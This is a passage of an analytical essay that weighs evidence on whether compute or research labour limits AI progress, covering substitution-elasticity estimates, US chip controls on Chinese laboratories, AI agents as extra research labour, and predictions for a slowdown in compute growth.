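Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, so either can replace the other fairly easily. With equal weights, ten times the labour and the same compute would produce about 4.6 times the output.

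Whitfill and Wu then measured K as the number of experiments each company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models, because a realistic experiment needs more compute as models grow. Although each operation had become cheaper, the price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

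The choice between these versions depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If runs a thousandth of the size teach researchers what they need, they can do a thousand experiments with the compute of one full-size run. But small runs may become less informative if the gap between them and frontier runs keeps growing. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. This favours the version that counts frontier experiments, though it doesn't imply that σ is zero.

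Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on 27 yearly observations and the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is close to the boundary between substitutes and complements.

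An experiment would be better than more statistics of this kind, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials. A laboratory could give some teams ten times the usual number of chips, some ten times the usual labour, some both and some neither. Every team would try to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, and the laboratory would then test their improvements in a much larger run. Without that final step, the trial would count ideas that work only in small models and make labour look more useful than it is. A trial of a few weeks would also miss ideas that take years to develop.

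### Chip controls on Chinese laboratories

US export controls come close to testing the hardware view, because they restrict some laboratories' access to chips without directly changing their staff or ideas. If compute is the main limit on progress, those laboratories should fall behind by roughly as much as their supply of compute does. If ideas or engineering can make up for missing compute, they should fall behind by less.

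A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced American chips in overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot usually has about six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

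It is hard to interpret that forecast without knowing how much of Moonshot's compute is overseas. The production function shows why. Suppose the two inputs again have equal weight, labour stays the same, and the wait between releases grows as output falls:

| Share of compute lost | Wait if labour easily replaces compute (ρ = 0.9) | Wait if it hardly does (ρ = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 10.5 months |
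| 80% | 10 months | 26 months |

If Moonshot lost half of its compute and its next release took 12 months or more, that would mean researchers can hardly make up for missing chips. If it lost 80% and the release took 12 months, that would mean they can make up for most of the loss. Moonshot could change how much it puts into each release, so its models' abilities would be a better measure than its release schedule.

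The largest confounder is distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for other companies to train on their models' answers, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that this coincided with the new chip rule. The Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters in November. The Business Times reports that safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports similar constraints on DeepSeek.

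Distillation also makes the record before 2026 harder to interpret. If Chinese companies kept up partly by training on American models' outputs, some of their apparent efficiency came from compute that American companies had paid for. A slowdown after both changes could reflect fewer chips, worse training data, or both. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing companies that relied heavily on overseas chips with companies that relied mainly on distillation.

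The controls also changed direction over time. In January 2026 the US government moved from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) states that exporters already needed licences to supply advanced chips to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China. But Quartz (2026) reports doubts about whether Chinese companies had obtained such chips through overseas subsidiaries without those licences. A study that treated Chinese laboratories as if they had no access to these chips at any point would exaggerate how well they had managed without them.

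Chinese laboratories might also improve because their researchers are gaining skill and experience, or slow down because some of them leave. A long shortage could push them to find more efficient methods. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If outside tests confirm this, it will support the view that better ideas can reduce the hardware needed. But Z.AI built the model on an existing one, and parameter counts alone don't show how much total compute each approach used.

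### Many engineers, few chips

AI agents may provide a test by making labour abundant while chips remain scarce. Laboratories already use models to write low-level code and run experiments. If engineering has been the bottleneck, progress at a given level of compute should speed up a lot. If compute is the bottleneck, the agents will produce more ideas and code than laboratories have chips to test.

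Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests watching for the point when a laboratory's AI systems alone could do as much research as its human researchers alone. Because the two have different strengths, it guesses that together they would contribute perhaps ten times as much as the humans alone. In the production function, that is a tenfold rise in L. With compute fixed, research output would then rise about fivefold at ρ = 0.9, but by only 15% at ρ = −5.

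Agents also need chips that could otherwise run experiments. If a laboratory diverts 20% of its experimental compute to agents that increase its labour tenfold, output still rises 5.2-fold at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = −5, output falls by 8%, because the lost experiments matter more than the extra labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats the compute for running AI researchers separately from the compute for experiments and for training. It also lists human labour as a possible bottleneck if agents can do only some parts of the research.

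Tadepalli models research as many tasks that all need doing, so speeding up some of them helps less and less while people still have to do the rest. A more efficient AI does more of the work it can already do, and a more capable one takes over tasks that only humans could do before. But the model leaves out limits on experimental and training compute, so it can't show whether chips or labour would hold research back.

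The early evidence is hard to interpret. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent from 2025 whose discoveries cut the time to train a language model by 1%. Newer agents can do far more, but laboratories adopted them while also buying more chips and better data. Agents are also best at tasks that can be scored quickly and automatically, such as speeding up code. Faster progress on those tasks wouldn't show that agents could find a successor to the transformer.

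Today's AI models may be worse at working on a successor to the transformer than on the transformer itself. Forethought points out that they learned about transformers from millions of human-written posts and programs, and that no such collection will exist for a newly invented method. Developers would have to generate examples or improve how models learn from a few. Abundant AI labour could therefore speed up engineering on the existing design much more than it speeds up the switch to another.

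A useful test would track each year how much compute a laboratory needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and compare teams that have many agents with similar teams that have few but run the same number of experiments. Outsiders can't run this test because laboratories keep the necessary figures private.

### What each position predicts if compute growth slows

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year forever, and shortages of memory, factory capacity and electricity could slow it soon. A slowdown would test all four positions, provided that their supporters state in advance what they expect:

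| Position | What should happen when compute growth slows | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures are replaceable | Progress slows, and changing the architecture doesn't restore the old pace | Transformers stall while chips are plentiful, and well-funded replacements keep failing |
| One missing idea is the limit | The missing abilities stay missing until someone finds the idea, then arrive quickly | Ordinary improvements to existing methods supply those abilities |
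| Hardware and budgets set the pace | Progress slows roughly in step with compute | Progress stays near its old pace for years on flat compute |
| Engineering sets the pace | Progress slows less, especially at the best-run laboratories | Much more engineering effort makes little difference on flat compute |

Alexander's main claim is about a stall while chips are still plentiful, so a slowdown in compute doesn't test it. If such a stall happened, two years of failed replacements would be strong evidence against him, because he expects only a few months. A quick recovery would count against Gwern's view that the field stops when nobody finds the next curve.

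People who believe AI is missing an idea need to name an ability that depends on it. Otherwise they can respond to every new success by saying that it never needed the idea. Byrnes has named one, which is building a large company without human help. A language model that did this would refute him, but slower progress on exam questions would be weak evidence either way. Sutskever's forecast is harder to refute because he expects current methods to keep improving and still lack something important.

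The hardware and engineering positions differ mainly in how much progress would survive if compute stopped growing. Suppose training compute had been growing fivefold a year while methods improved threefold, so that effective compute grew fifteenfold. If methods kept improving at the same rate on flat compute, progress would continue at 41% of its old pace, measured in logarithms. But some methods help only because budgets are growing. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. These are the possible results for two estimates of how fast methods improve:

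| Annual gain from methods while compute was growing | Remaining pace if methods are unaffected | Remaining pace if they advance half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 41% | 20% |
| 10-fold | 59% | 29% |

If training runs stopped growing and progress fell to less than a fifth of its old pace and stayed there, that would strongly support the hardware view. If progress stayed above half its old pace for several years, engineering or ideas would have to explain most of what remained. Results in between would be harder to interpret, because nobody knows how fast methods were improving beforehand. Laboratories might also keep buying chips for experiments, which would help methods improve and make hardware look less important than it was.

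The cause of a slowdown in compute growth also matters. If models stop improving, investors may cut spending on chips, in which case slow progress caused the slowdown. A shortage of memory or electricity provides a cleaner test because it can reduce compute growth while models are still improving and companies still want to spend. Researchers also have to choose the measure of progress beforehand, since exam scores and the length of tasks that models can complete may lead to different conclusions.

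In 2022, Karpathy used his experiment with a 1989 network to forecast that, if the next 33 years resemble the last 33, neural networks in 2055 will have basically the same design as those of 2022 but be about ten million times larger. Improving the details of the model and its training would roughly halve a 2022 network's error, but reducing it much further would take more computing power. This is largely the hardware view, with some role for engineering. A small network in 2055 that used a different kind of learning and beat a 2022 frontier model with the same data and compute would be strong evidence against that view.
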